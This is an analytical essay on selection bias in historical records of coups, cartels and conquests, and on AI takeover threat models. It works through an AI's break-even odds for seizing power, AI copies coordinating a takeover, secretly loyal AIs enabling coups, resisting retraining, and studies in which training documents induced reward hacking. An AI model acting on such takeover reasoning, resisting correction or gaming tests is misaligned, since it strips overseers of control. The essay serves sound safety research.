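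The match is limited evidence for the formula because nobody has measured the value of 6 it uses. A value of 2 would give 60% and a value of 8 would give 90%, so the formula can fit almost any success rate after the fact. A simpler explanation is that presidents command the army and the state broadcaster before they start.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. In a strict version of Capozza's argument, a president with more control over the army reaches 80% odds sooner and so tries more often, but does not succeed more often. The success rate should depend instead on what the president faces after leaving office. A president who expects to go to prison should accept worse odds, and so fail more often, than one with equal control of the army and a clean record. If control is what matters, presidents with more control should succeed more often, whatever they face after leaving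 office.

To test this, researchers would need to measure control before each attempt, for example by recording who appointed the senior commanders. They would also need to record criminal investigations, term limits and polling, and to include presidents who never attempted a self-coup. Chin and Wright list 46 self-coup attempts, of which at most nine failed, too few to separate the explanations. Pedro Castillo's failure in Peru fits Capozza's account well. He announced that he was dissolving Congress hours before it was due to vote on removing him, and the army did not support him.

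Bell and Sudduth (2017) found in *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War* that about a quarter of coup attempts take place during civil wars. Civil war makes an attempt more likely but significantly less likely to succeed. The risk of an attempt is much higher when the rebels are strong enough to threaten the government's survival.

Plotters attempt more coups during war and fail more often, which suggests that war lowers the value of staying put. If war only weakened governments, coups should succeed at least as often, and if it only made coups harder, plotters should attempt fewer. An officer who may soon die at the front, or face a rebel victory, might value staying put at −4 and would then accept a 30% chance of success. War may also shift attempts toward junior officers, who usually fail more often. But they may be gambling because they have little to lose, as the soldiers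 who rebelled in Niger in August 2026 perhaps were.

### Can statistics correct for selection?

Economists have a standard method for analyzing self-selected samples. In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu uses it to estimate two equations together, one for whether a coup attempt happens in a given country and year, and one for whether it succeeds. Each equation has an error term for factors missing from the data, such as a quarrel between the president and the chief of staff. If the error terms are positively correlated, unmeasured conditions that encourage attempts also help them succeed.

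Zhu estimated that correlation at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. But the estimate is so imprecise that chance would produce one at least this large about 44% of the time if the true correlation were zero. Zhu infers that selection bias may be weaker than expected, but a safer conclusion is that the data can't distinguish strong selection from none.

One reason is that the method works best with a variable that affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether they succeed. Zhu used the number of previous coups in the country, assuming that it does not directly affect whether the next attempt succeeds. But this number had little effect on attempts, so it could do little to separate the equation for attempts from the one for success. The assumption is also doubtful, since officers who have seen several coups may be better at organising one.

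Baker and colleagues try to separate how much people want a coup from how feasible it is. In their model, each person gets a private and imperfect impression of the regime's strength and joins the coup if the regime looks weak enough. A regime with a strength of 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everybody does. In between, the coup succeeds if the share of people who join at least equals the regime's strength.

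Let *b* be the gain from joining a winning coup, measured in units of the loss from joining a failed one. Someone who is exactly undecided must put the chance of success at 1/(1 + *b*), which is the break-even formula with a winning value of *b*, a failing value of −1 and an outside option of 0. When everyone's impressions are very accurate, this undecided person has no idea how many others are more optimistic, and so treats every level of participation as equally likely. The chance that participation reaches a regime's strength *θ* is then 1 − *θ*. Setting this equal to 1/(1 + *b*) gives the strongest regime that the coup can overthrow:

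*θ* = *b* / (1 + *b*)

The coup can defeat regimes with a strength of up to one half if the gain equals the loss, and up to three quarters if the gain is three times the loss, because more people are then willing to join.

Baker and colleagues' model predicts that a bigger prize will raise the success rate of coups because it attracts more supporters, while Capozza's predicts a lower rate because plotters will accept worse odds. In the formula for a single plotter, raising the value of winning from 10 to 30 lowers the break-even odds from 50% to 25%. Researchers could test these predictions if they had a measure of plotters' expected gains that did not depend on how the coup turned out.

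Baker and colleagues' model assumes that an attempt happens whenever the average gain from a successful coup is positive, however strong the regime is. It therefore leaves out the selection that Capozza describes, and can't settle the matter by itself. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that direct figures on how many people took part in each coup are rarely available. Such figures would help show how well participants could judge the regime's strength.

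Selection also affects their finding that regimes with more precautions against coups appeared weaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments adopt such precautions because they are already in danger. The finding therefore does not show that the precautions weaken regimes.

### Records that exaggerate failure

Missing cases can also make seeking power look worse than it is. Competition authorities' files are full of cartels that were penalized, because the successful ones stayed secret. In the earlier example, a firm gained $90 million from a cartel and paid an average penalty of $113 million if caught. A historian who read only the prosecution files would find that firms lost an average of $23 million. But if the authorities catch 30 of every 100 firms, the other 70 keep their $90 million, and the average gain across all 100 is $56 million.

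The caught cartels may also differ from the rest. A cartel with many members has more people who might confess, so the files probably contain too many large, quarrelsome cartels and too few small, stable ones. But a cartel that raises prices sharply may be easier to catch because its customers become suspicious, in which case the files would overstate the typical gain.

Some successful power grabs are never recorded as power grabs. Lists of self-coups leave out leaders who persuaded a friendly court to remove their term limits. If a company shut out a rival and was never sued for it, business histories describe it as having competed well.

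Writers also like a dramatic fall. Many books and documentaries cover Nicolae Ceaușescu's last speech and execution, but few people know about the last days of autocrats who died of old age in office. Readers may therefore overestimate how often dictators are executed. In Goemans's data, even among leaders who lost office irregularly, only 18% died violently within a year.

These biases do not simply cancel out. Coup lists probably overstate a new plot's chance of success because they miss plots that collapsed early, while cartel files probably understate how profitable price-fixing is.

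### The conquistadors as precedents

Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, are perhaps the most striking examples of a small group seizing enormous power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest advantage. Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he concludes that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

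Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him for a time. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, but he captured it the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies.

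Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the ocean's most important ports. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

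Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. He attributes the rest to experience and diplomatic cunning. They knew when they could break their word, and they found allies among people who already hated the local rulers.

To the objection that he chose three winners, Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests by people from one small region, within a few decades, can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that there was no large pool of failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. He also says that he had never heard of Afonso before the day he began the article, and that he found him by looking for a third case, which the first two had led him to expect.

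The clustering is good evidence that the conquerors had some real advantage and were not just lucky. But it also means the three cases are not independent trials. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself points out. And we can't learn how many conquerors failed by searching for another who succeeded.

Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, later tried to conquer Florida. He landed in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, but only four members of the expedition reached Spanish territory in Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich in Peru with Pizarro, led another expedition into North America in 1539 and died there three years later without conquering anything. Afonso de Albuquerque also failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. These targets were smaller than the Aztec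 empire, but a captain setting out from Cuba or Goa could not know whether his expedition would succeed.

Other critics said that disease, more than cunning or technology, had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign supports him, because plague played no part in it. Events in Mexico also support him, because Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox spread, and the disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies. Peru is a weaker case for Kokotajlo, since plague and civil war had already divided the empire when Pizarro arrived.

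Selecting winners matters less for Kokotajlo's main claim than it would for a claim about odds, because he says only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and one clear case is enough to show that something is possible. To estimate how often they succeed, a historian would need to list every small expedition of the period before looking at the results.

Even these chosen winners did not all do well out of their victories. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and political enemies at home had Afonso replaced. The native allies who made up nearly all of Cortés's army were also on the winning side, but the Spanish then broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

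### How much text each outcome gets

Most people learn about power from books, news and films, which cover some cases far more than others. Suppose half of all attempts to gain power succeed, but writers produce four times as much text about each success as about each failure. For every 100 attempts, there would be 200 units of text about successes and 50 about failures, so 80% of the text would describe success.

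More generally, if a share *s* of attempts succeed and each success gets *k* times as much text as a failure, the share of text about success is

*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

The table applies this to the two success rates from the Cline Center's list, rounding the first to 50%.

| Text per success, compared with a failure | If 50% succeed | If 41% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% | 26% |
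| The same | 50% | 41% |
| Twice as much | 67% | 58% |
| Four times as much | 80% | 73% |
| Ten times as much | 91% | 87% |

The factor of four is only an illustration, but for coups the factor is probably above one. A plotter who wins goes on to rule a country, and every speech, war and budget adds to the written record, while a plotter who loses may get a few days of news. Some failed coups are famous only because their leaders later gained power. Hitler's 1923 putsch in Munich would be little known if he had not become chancellor ten years later. For cartels the factor is probably below one, because a cartel that is never caught leaves almost no written record.

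A reader who knew how much more text each success gets than each failure could correct for the difference. If 80% of the text describes successes, and each success gets four times as much text as each failure, then the text covers equal numbers of both. In practice nobody knows this ratio, and it varies from one kind of power-seeking to another. Counting cases instead of pages removes this particular error, but a person or a language model that has learned from thousands of stories may not keep such a count.

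## What an AI could soundly infer from the record

An AI could go through every recorded coup, cartel and dominant firm, which few human readers would do, and correct for missing cases as far as anyone can. It would then know how seeking power has turned out for people and companies. To judge its own prospects, it would also need to know what power is worth to it, how likely it is to succeed, and what will happen to it if it fails or does nothing. These are the terms of the break-even formula, and they may be very different for an AI than for a colonel planning a coup.

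The AI here is an agent, meaning a system that makes plans and acts on them to achieve goals in the world. Researchers call it misaligned if it has goals its developers did not intend.

### Whether an AI would want power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that power is useful for so many different goals that capable agents will tend to seek it. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value its own survival. Money, information and computing power are also useful for many goals.

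Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put this idea into mathematical form. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of gambles over possible outcomes. If we know nothing about an agent's goals and it must choose between two positions, it is more likely to choose one that offers everything the other does and something extra. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would run a small risk to get it.

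Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. A good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0.

| Agent | Value of position A | Value of position B |
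|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes good and one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome good and three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers A, and the one that is hard to please prefers B. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

The thesis is more predictive for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better than that, whatever the agent's goals. Whether the agent should gamble on reaching it still depends on its prospects if it doesn't. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.1 should gamble at any chance of success above 10%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.9 needs a chance above 90%. Tarsney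 thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody gets near absolute power and trying is dangerous.

A person can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of the others chose. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. They would come into conflict only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way.

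*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that writers on AI risk have conflated several claims. Power may help many agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

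Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that most ways of assigning values to an agent's possible future states favour keeping more states within reach. Most therefore favour avoiding shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent also can't leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd because its states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

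Thorstad's evidence from language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of what an agent would do with real power. But his objection to the general argument doesn't depend on that example.

Tarsney and Turner study agents with random goals because outsiders may not know an AI's goals. An AI that knew its own goals could skip the general thesis and assess directly how far power would help with them. If it wanted to finish a piece of software, extra computing power might help a lot, while ruling a country might hardly help. If it wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in this field, it could use almost any amount of power.

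### What else enters the calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI will seek power only if power would be useful to it, it cares about results over a long enough period to gain power and then use it, and seeking power is its best option overall. He says people often stop after showing the first of these. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers.

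Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for escaping human control with its best alternative. The choice depends on the chance of success, how much the AI values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with the alternative. The main addition to the break-even formula used so far is the AI's dislike of what it would have to do, which lowers the value of winning.

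In one of his examples, an employee could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and then go on the run. Suppose the money is worth 10 to her, but life on the run takes away 3 and her dislike of lying and stealing takes away another 2, so success is worth 5. Suppose failure is worth −10.

| Her situation | Value of winning | Value of her job | Break-even odds |
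|---|---|---|---|
| Has scruples and a good job | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| Has no scruples | 7 | 2 | 71% |
| Has scruples but faces ruin if she does nothing | 5 | −5 | 33% |

With these numbers, only the employee who faces ruin should attempt the theft. Developers can similarly make an AI safer by improving its alternatives, giving it scruples or making success less likely, and none of these has to be perfect. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong.

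Most of this protection disappears if taking over is very easy. When success is certain, the value of failure no longer matters, and the AI only has to prefer winning to staying put. Suppose winning is worth 10, staying put 9 and failing −100. The break-even probability of success is 109/110, or about 99.1%, so the AI should hold back at 99% but go ahead at 99.9%. An AI with many routes to power could also choose one that its scruples happened to allow. The human record is little guide to takeovers that are almost certain to succeed, since even coups in which nobody threatens force fail about 15% of the time.

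Carlsmith thinks the classic writing on AI risk mostly had this kind of AI in mind. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would be in that position if progress were very fast. But by then people would already have other AIs that were nearly as capable, and could use them to improve security and watch the new one. This would create a different risk, because the AIs watching it might cooperate with it, or stop obeying people for reasons of their own.

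### Getting rich lawfully

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI, argues that even a misaligned AI would usually do better by trading than by taking over. An AI that wanted paperclips could earn wages and buy them, and a more skilled AI would earn more. A violent takeover would waste resources and might fail, and each additional ally would make it more likely that someone exposed the plot. In the break-even formula, lawful trade raises the value of the outside option.

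Barnett also doubts that one AI could take over while it had competitors of similar strength. He notes that a single person, company or country rarely holds more than about 80% of the wealth or power in its field. Standard Oil and Google both passed that level, but each in only a few markets. He adds that if people did become too weak to resist, an AI would gain less by defeating them, since they would no longer threaten it. He expects AIs to want secure property rights partly because each will eventually become obsolete and will not want newer AIs to take what it owns.

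Critics reply that the losses from a war could be tiny compared with the gains from winning it. An AI that expected to use the resources of other planets and stars might hardly care if a war on Earth delayed its plans by 50 years. People would also remain a threat as long as they could build new AIs with different goals. And property is safe only while the people with armed force respect it. If AIs owned 95% of all capital but had no vote, governments might tax or seize it, which would give the AIs a reason to acquire force of their own.

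Another objection is that a misaligned AI may have to use any advantage quickly if it expects a newer model to replace it or people to get better at controlling AI. Barnett accepts that this is a real problem. He proposes giving AIs legal rights and a place in existing institutions before they have reason to band together and revolt.

Even if he is right that an AI would rather bargain than fight, people could still do badly out of the bargain. Suppose an AI is certain to win a war that would use up 2% of everything at stake. It should refuse any deal that gives it less than 98%, so people could keep at most 2%, which might be less than they need to live on. They could keep more only if they could make the AI lose more by fighting.

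### Why a bargain might fail

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks AIs and people might fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from one. His argument builds on Fearon's bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or see how it makes decisions, and nobody has fought such a war before, so both sides could easily overrate their chances of winning. AI capabilities also keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, so a deal that suits an AI this year may not suit it next year, when the AI may be strong enough to break it.

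Goldstein adds that countries often limit a war by sparing cities or civilians, or by stopping at a border. These limits work because both sides have cities, civilians and territory, and both can recognise the rule. An AI may have none of these, so it is hard to see what rule each side would expect the other to keep. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and capping their growth, which would address the first two problems.

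*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so the developer can shut down or retrain a misaligned AI whenever it likes. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. The paper illustrates the problem with the following payoffs.

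| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to do the worst they can. A legal right not to be deleted could help, but only under some assumptions. The AI would submit while people exploit its work only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they got more than 3,000. They can divide a total of 5,000 so that both conditions hold, but not a total of 3,999. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep respecting the right.

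Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each trade leaves both sides better off, so the value of peace grows over time. Suppose future trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, which brings 1,000 instead of nothing.

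Their argument applies to AIs strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but not to be sure of winning. An AI that could easily overpower everyone might not need to trade.

### Where the human record transfers badly

About half of coup attempts succeed, but an AI should not treat that figure as its own odds. Most of the people behind those attempts were soldiers who commanded troops and had waited for a moment that looked promising. An AI's situation would differ in almost every factor that determines whether an attempt is worthwhile.

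| Part of the calculation | Human plotters | An AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | Exile, prison or death | Deletion or retraining, which it may or may not mind |
| Waiting | Usually a job and a salary | Possibly retraining or replacement |
| Finding allies | Must persuade people who might inform on them | May have many copies with the same goals |
| Staying in power | Faces ambitious insiders and old age | Does not age, but newer AIs may be stronger |

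The difference in the first two rows could make an AI much more willing to gamble. If its developers are going to retrain it anyway, failing may be hardly worse than waiting. The nearest human parallel is an officer who expects a purge. Suppose winning is worth 10 to the AI, and failing and waiting are both worth 0. Then any chance of success is worth taking. If the AI can do lawful work while it waits, and that work is worth 1 to it, it needs a 10% chance of success to break even. If the work is worth 5, it needs a 50% chance.

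But an AI doesn't have to dislike retraining. If it wants what its developers want, it should welcome having them correct its mistakes. If it cares only about its current task, it has no reason to mind being retrained next week. Retraining is a threat mainly to an AI with long-term goals that its developers would remove.

Working with copies of itself could make it much easier for an AI to organise an attempt to seize power. A colonel has to sound out other officers, any of whom might report the plot to the president. Copies of an AI might share the same goals and be able to predict one another's choices without communicating, which would largely solve the coordination problem that Singh considers central to a coup. But Carlsmith points out that each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a selfish person would, and that people can monitor what copies send to one another.

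If people catch one copy of an AI plotting, they have good reason to suspect all the others and shut them down too. And if one copy overrates its chances, the rest probably make the same mistake, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence that a plan will work than agreement among a thousand independent judges.

Companies may be a better parallel for AIs than coup leaders in some ways. A company can't go to prison or die a painful death, and Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives companies the contract and property rights they propose for AIs. The cartel record suggests that fines alone often fail to deter companies. But courts can jail the people who run a company, and an AI acting alone may have nobody running it.

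### Coups with AI helpers

AI could also change the odds for human plotters. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do all these jobs and so remove that check. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level AI, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain.

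In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him personally. The developers are under pressure to deploy the robots quickly, so they train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of an AI company replaces its staff with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation of AIs secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces are using AIs that will obey him in a coup.

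A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military systems. The group might not need to control most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

If this is right, the historical record probably understates how well such plotters would do. Soldiers who wait to see who is winning often decide the outcome of a coup, but robots that obeyed one person would not wait. Such a ruler would also be safer after taking power, because loyal AIs would have replaced the insiders who overthrow so many dictators. Selectorate theory suggests that he could also keep the money that other rulers pay their backers.

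The ruler would still depend on the AIs being as loyal as they seemed. Forethought warns that a misaligned AI might help with the coup and then take power for itself, as a presidential guard can turn on the president. AIs trained to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the check that soldiers and officials now provide. Forethought also recommends that outside experts test AIs for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

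### Attitudes to risk

Two agents can agree about the odds and rewards and still make different choices if one is more cautious. Suppose an agent can either take 5 units of a resource for certain or accept a 10% chance of 100 units and otherwise get nothing. An agent for which twice as much is twice as good should gamble, while one that values the square root of what it gets should take the 5 units.

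| How the agent values resources | Value of a sure 5 | Value of a 10% chance of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Gamble |
| By their square root | √5 ≈ 2.2 | 0.1 × √100 = 1 | Take the sure 5 |

The linear agent breaks even at a 5% chance of winning, and the more cautious square-root agent at about 22%. But the square-root agent will also gamble at lower odds if the prize is large enough. If it can choose between a sure 5 units and a 10% chance of winning, it should gamble on any prize above 500 units, and the prize for taking over the world would be far larger than that.

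Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests that people rarely try to take over the world in large part because they are cautious about resources. An AI therefore couldn't infer from human restraint that attempting a takeover would be a bad choice for an agent with different preferences. Forethought proposes training AIs to be very cautious, so that people could pay even a misaligned AI to cooperate.

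Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If it values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. A square-root agent would still want more than a quarter. Forethought therefore recommends a value function with a ceiling. For an AI with *w* dollars, one version is

*u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

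This value can never exceed 1, and it has already reached about 0.98 at $394. The whole universe is worth hardly more to such an AI than a few hundred dollars. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay what they promise, an offer of *x* dollars is enough when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

An offer of future pay with a total present value of $394 satisfies this. That is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. If the AI were 90% sure of payment, a total of about $81 would be enough.

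No payment works if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid, because the ceiling limits what any payment is worth to it. The proposal is therefore of little use against an AI that is almost certain to succeed. An AI might also be so cautious that it prefers a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 for honest work.

Critics also worry that a cautious AI would only put off a takeover until its odds were better. People could still benefit from the delay. Forethought suggests paying such AIs to reveal any misaligned goals and to help with safety research, which could make later, more powerful AIs easier to control.

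Developers may not be able to make an AI cautious when the stakes are highest. They can't safely train it on real chances to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles, perhaps with prizes below $1,000, and hope that its caution carried over. Forethought reports that in early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high hypothetical stakes.

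The training may also have side effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models trained on twelve versions of a constitution, a written description of the desired character, became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That might make an AI less attracted to a long takeover plan but more willing to cheat for a quick gain. The researchers advise developers not to rely on this training for safety until they understand such side effects.

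## What language models take from the record

Today's language models learned about coups and monopolies by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, rather than by analysing datasets. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then train the models further to be helpful and safe, which is called post-training. The pretraining text could give a model a false idea of how often seeking power works, and could also make the model more likely to act like the characters it has read about. Researchers have studied both effects, though hardly ever with coups or monopolies as the subject. They have also observed how models behave in simulated businesses and wars that reward aggression.

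### Skewed frequencies

People rarely write down what everyone already knows, so text overrepresents the unusual, a pattern called reporting bias. A writer is more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow, and a reader who had never seen one might conclude that most bananas are green. Text about coups probably overrepresents the plotters who won.

Researchers often use colour to test whether models correct for reporting bias, because people can easily supply the right answers. Some earlier tests relied on counts from Wikipedia, which had the same bias as the models, so *The World of an Octopus* (2021) asked people for the typical colours of objects instead. Early studies found that small models amplified the bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3, and concluded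 that they could overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

Greater scale does not seem to solve the problem everywhere. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that more data and bigger models did not improve image-and-text models at the kinds of reasoning that captions tend to leave out. Asking people to write more informative captions showed more promise. The trend could change at much larger scales, according to the paper.

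Models have also had trouble with probabilities. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that they could not reliably tell improbable events from impossible ones. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and Havaldar (2025) found that models did poorly overall when tested on how common various things are in real populations.

A model's answer also depends on how researchers ask. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that the probability a model gives to a word is not its estimate of how likely an event is. A model might put an 80% chance on "succeeded" as the next word in a sentence about a coup, because such sentences usually end that way, and still answer "about half" when someone asks for the success rate. The second answer may just repeat a published figure. Skewed text probably matters more for questions where no one has counted the cases, such as how often an ambitious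 official gains by undermining a colleague.

Forecasts of armed conflict are closer to the subject of coups. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict whether conflicts would escalate, using only what they had learned in training. In seven countries that get little coverage, including Somalia and Myanmar, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it happened in only 53. In four heavily covered countries, GPT-4o missed every escalation. Llama may have overpredicted escalation because the seven countries mostly make the news when there is fighting. But the two groups of countries differ in many ways besides coverage, and the two models made different mistakes.

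Post-training may also change how optimistic a model is. *OptimismBench* (2026) scored models' forecasts, with positive scores meaning too much optimism and negative scores too much pessimism. On business questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +7.9. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored +7.6, but its Sonnet 4.6 scored −6.5. *OptimismBench* attributes the gap between the two Anthropic models to different alignment training. If that is right, we cannot work out a model's beliefs about risky ventures just by counting successes and failures in its training text.

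Survivorship bias has received less attention. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that text dominated by surviving companies can give models systematic preferences. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a direct test, in which a model judges how useful a trait is for identifying good candidates when 90–95% of both good and bad candidates have it. This tests whether a model reasons well about a sample it is given, but not whether it detects what is missing from its own training text.

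A better test would hide the outcomes of real cases. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models the details available at the start of 200–500 clinical trials, asking for the chance of success, and comparing the answers with what happened. Researchers could do the same with coups, giving the plotters' ranks and the type of regime but removing names and dates so that the model could not rely on memorized results. No published study appears to have done this, or to have systematically collected models' estimates of how often coups, cartels and monopolies succeed.

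### Reading about bad behaviour

A model could estimate the odds correctly and still pick up bad habits from the text it is trained on. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model might rewrite the test that is supposed to check its code.

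Researchers generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said Claude never did this. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples to copy. After training several models on one set or the other, the researchers gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat and told them nobody would see their private reasoning.

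| Model | Before the documents | After reading that Claude cheats | After reading that Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The rate of reward hacking roughly doubled in these two models, but one of the other models did not get worse. More serious cheating stayed rare. In coding tasks, Haiku tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases if it had read that Claude cheats, compared with 0.02% if it had read neither set. Both figures were measured after a little further training that rewarded only correct formatting.

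Realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and almost all of the increase in deception, but smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery sometimes remained. In a further experiment, after post-training had suppressed the models' reasoning about rewards, the team trained them in a setting that encouraged cheating. Models previously trained on the bad documents then reasoned about rewards substantially more than the others. Training on such documents may therefore leave a tendency that ordinary tests miss and later training can bring back. However, the team used a very large number of documents and presented the work as preliminary.

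In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models almost from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AIs facing important decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. For another model, the researchers removed most of the text about AI.

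They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The bad action would often have helped an AI gain resources or avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of results below, but not like those in the second.

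| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AIs had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while stories about bad AIs had a small effect that did not. The stories about good AIs often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, which may be why they worked better than removing the subject.

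Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about good AIs. Even the model that had read about bad AIs throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But adding documents about bad AIs only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in bad choices.

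These were small models answering two-option questions, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. A model that picks the better answer might still behave badly over a long task. But the experiment shows that a fairly small share of the text can change a model's choices.

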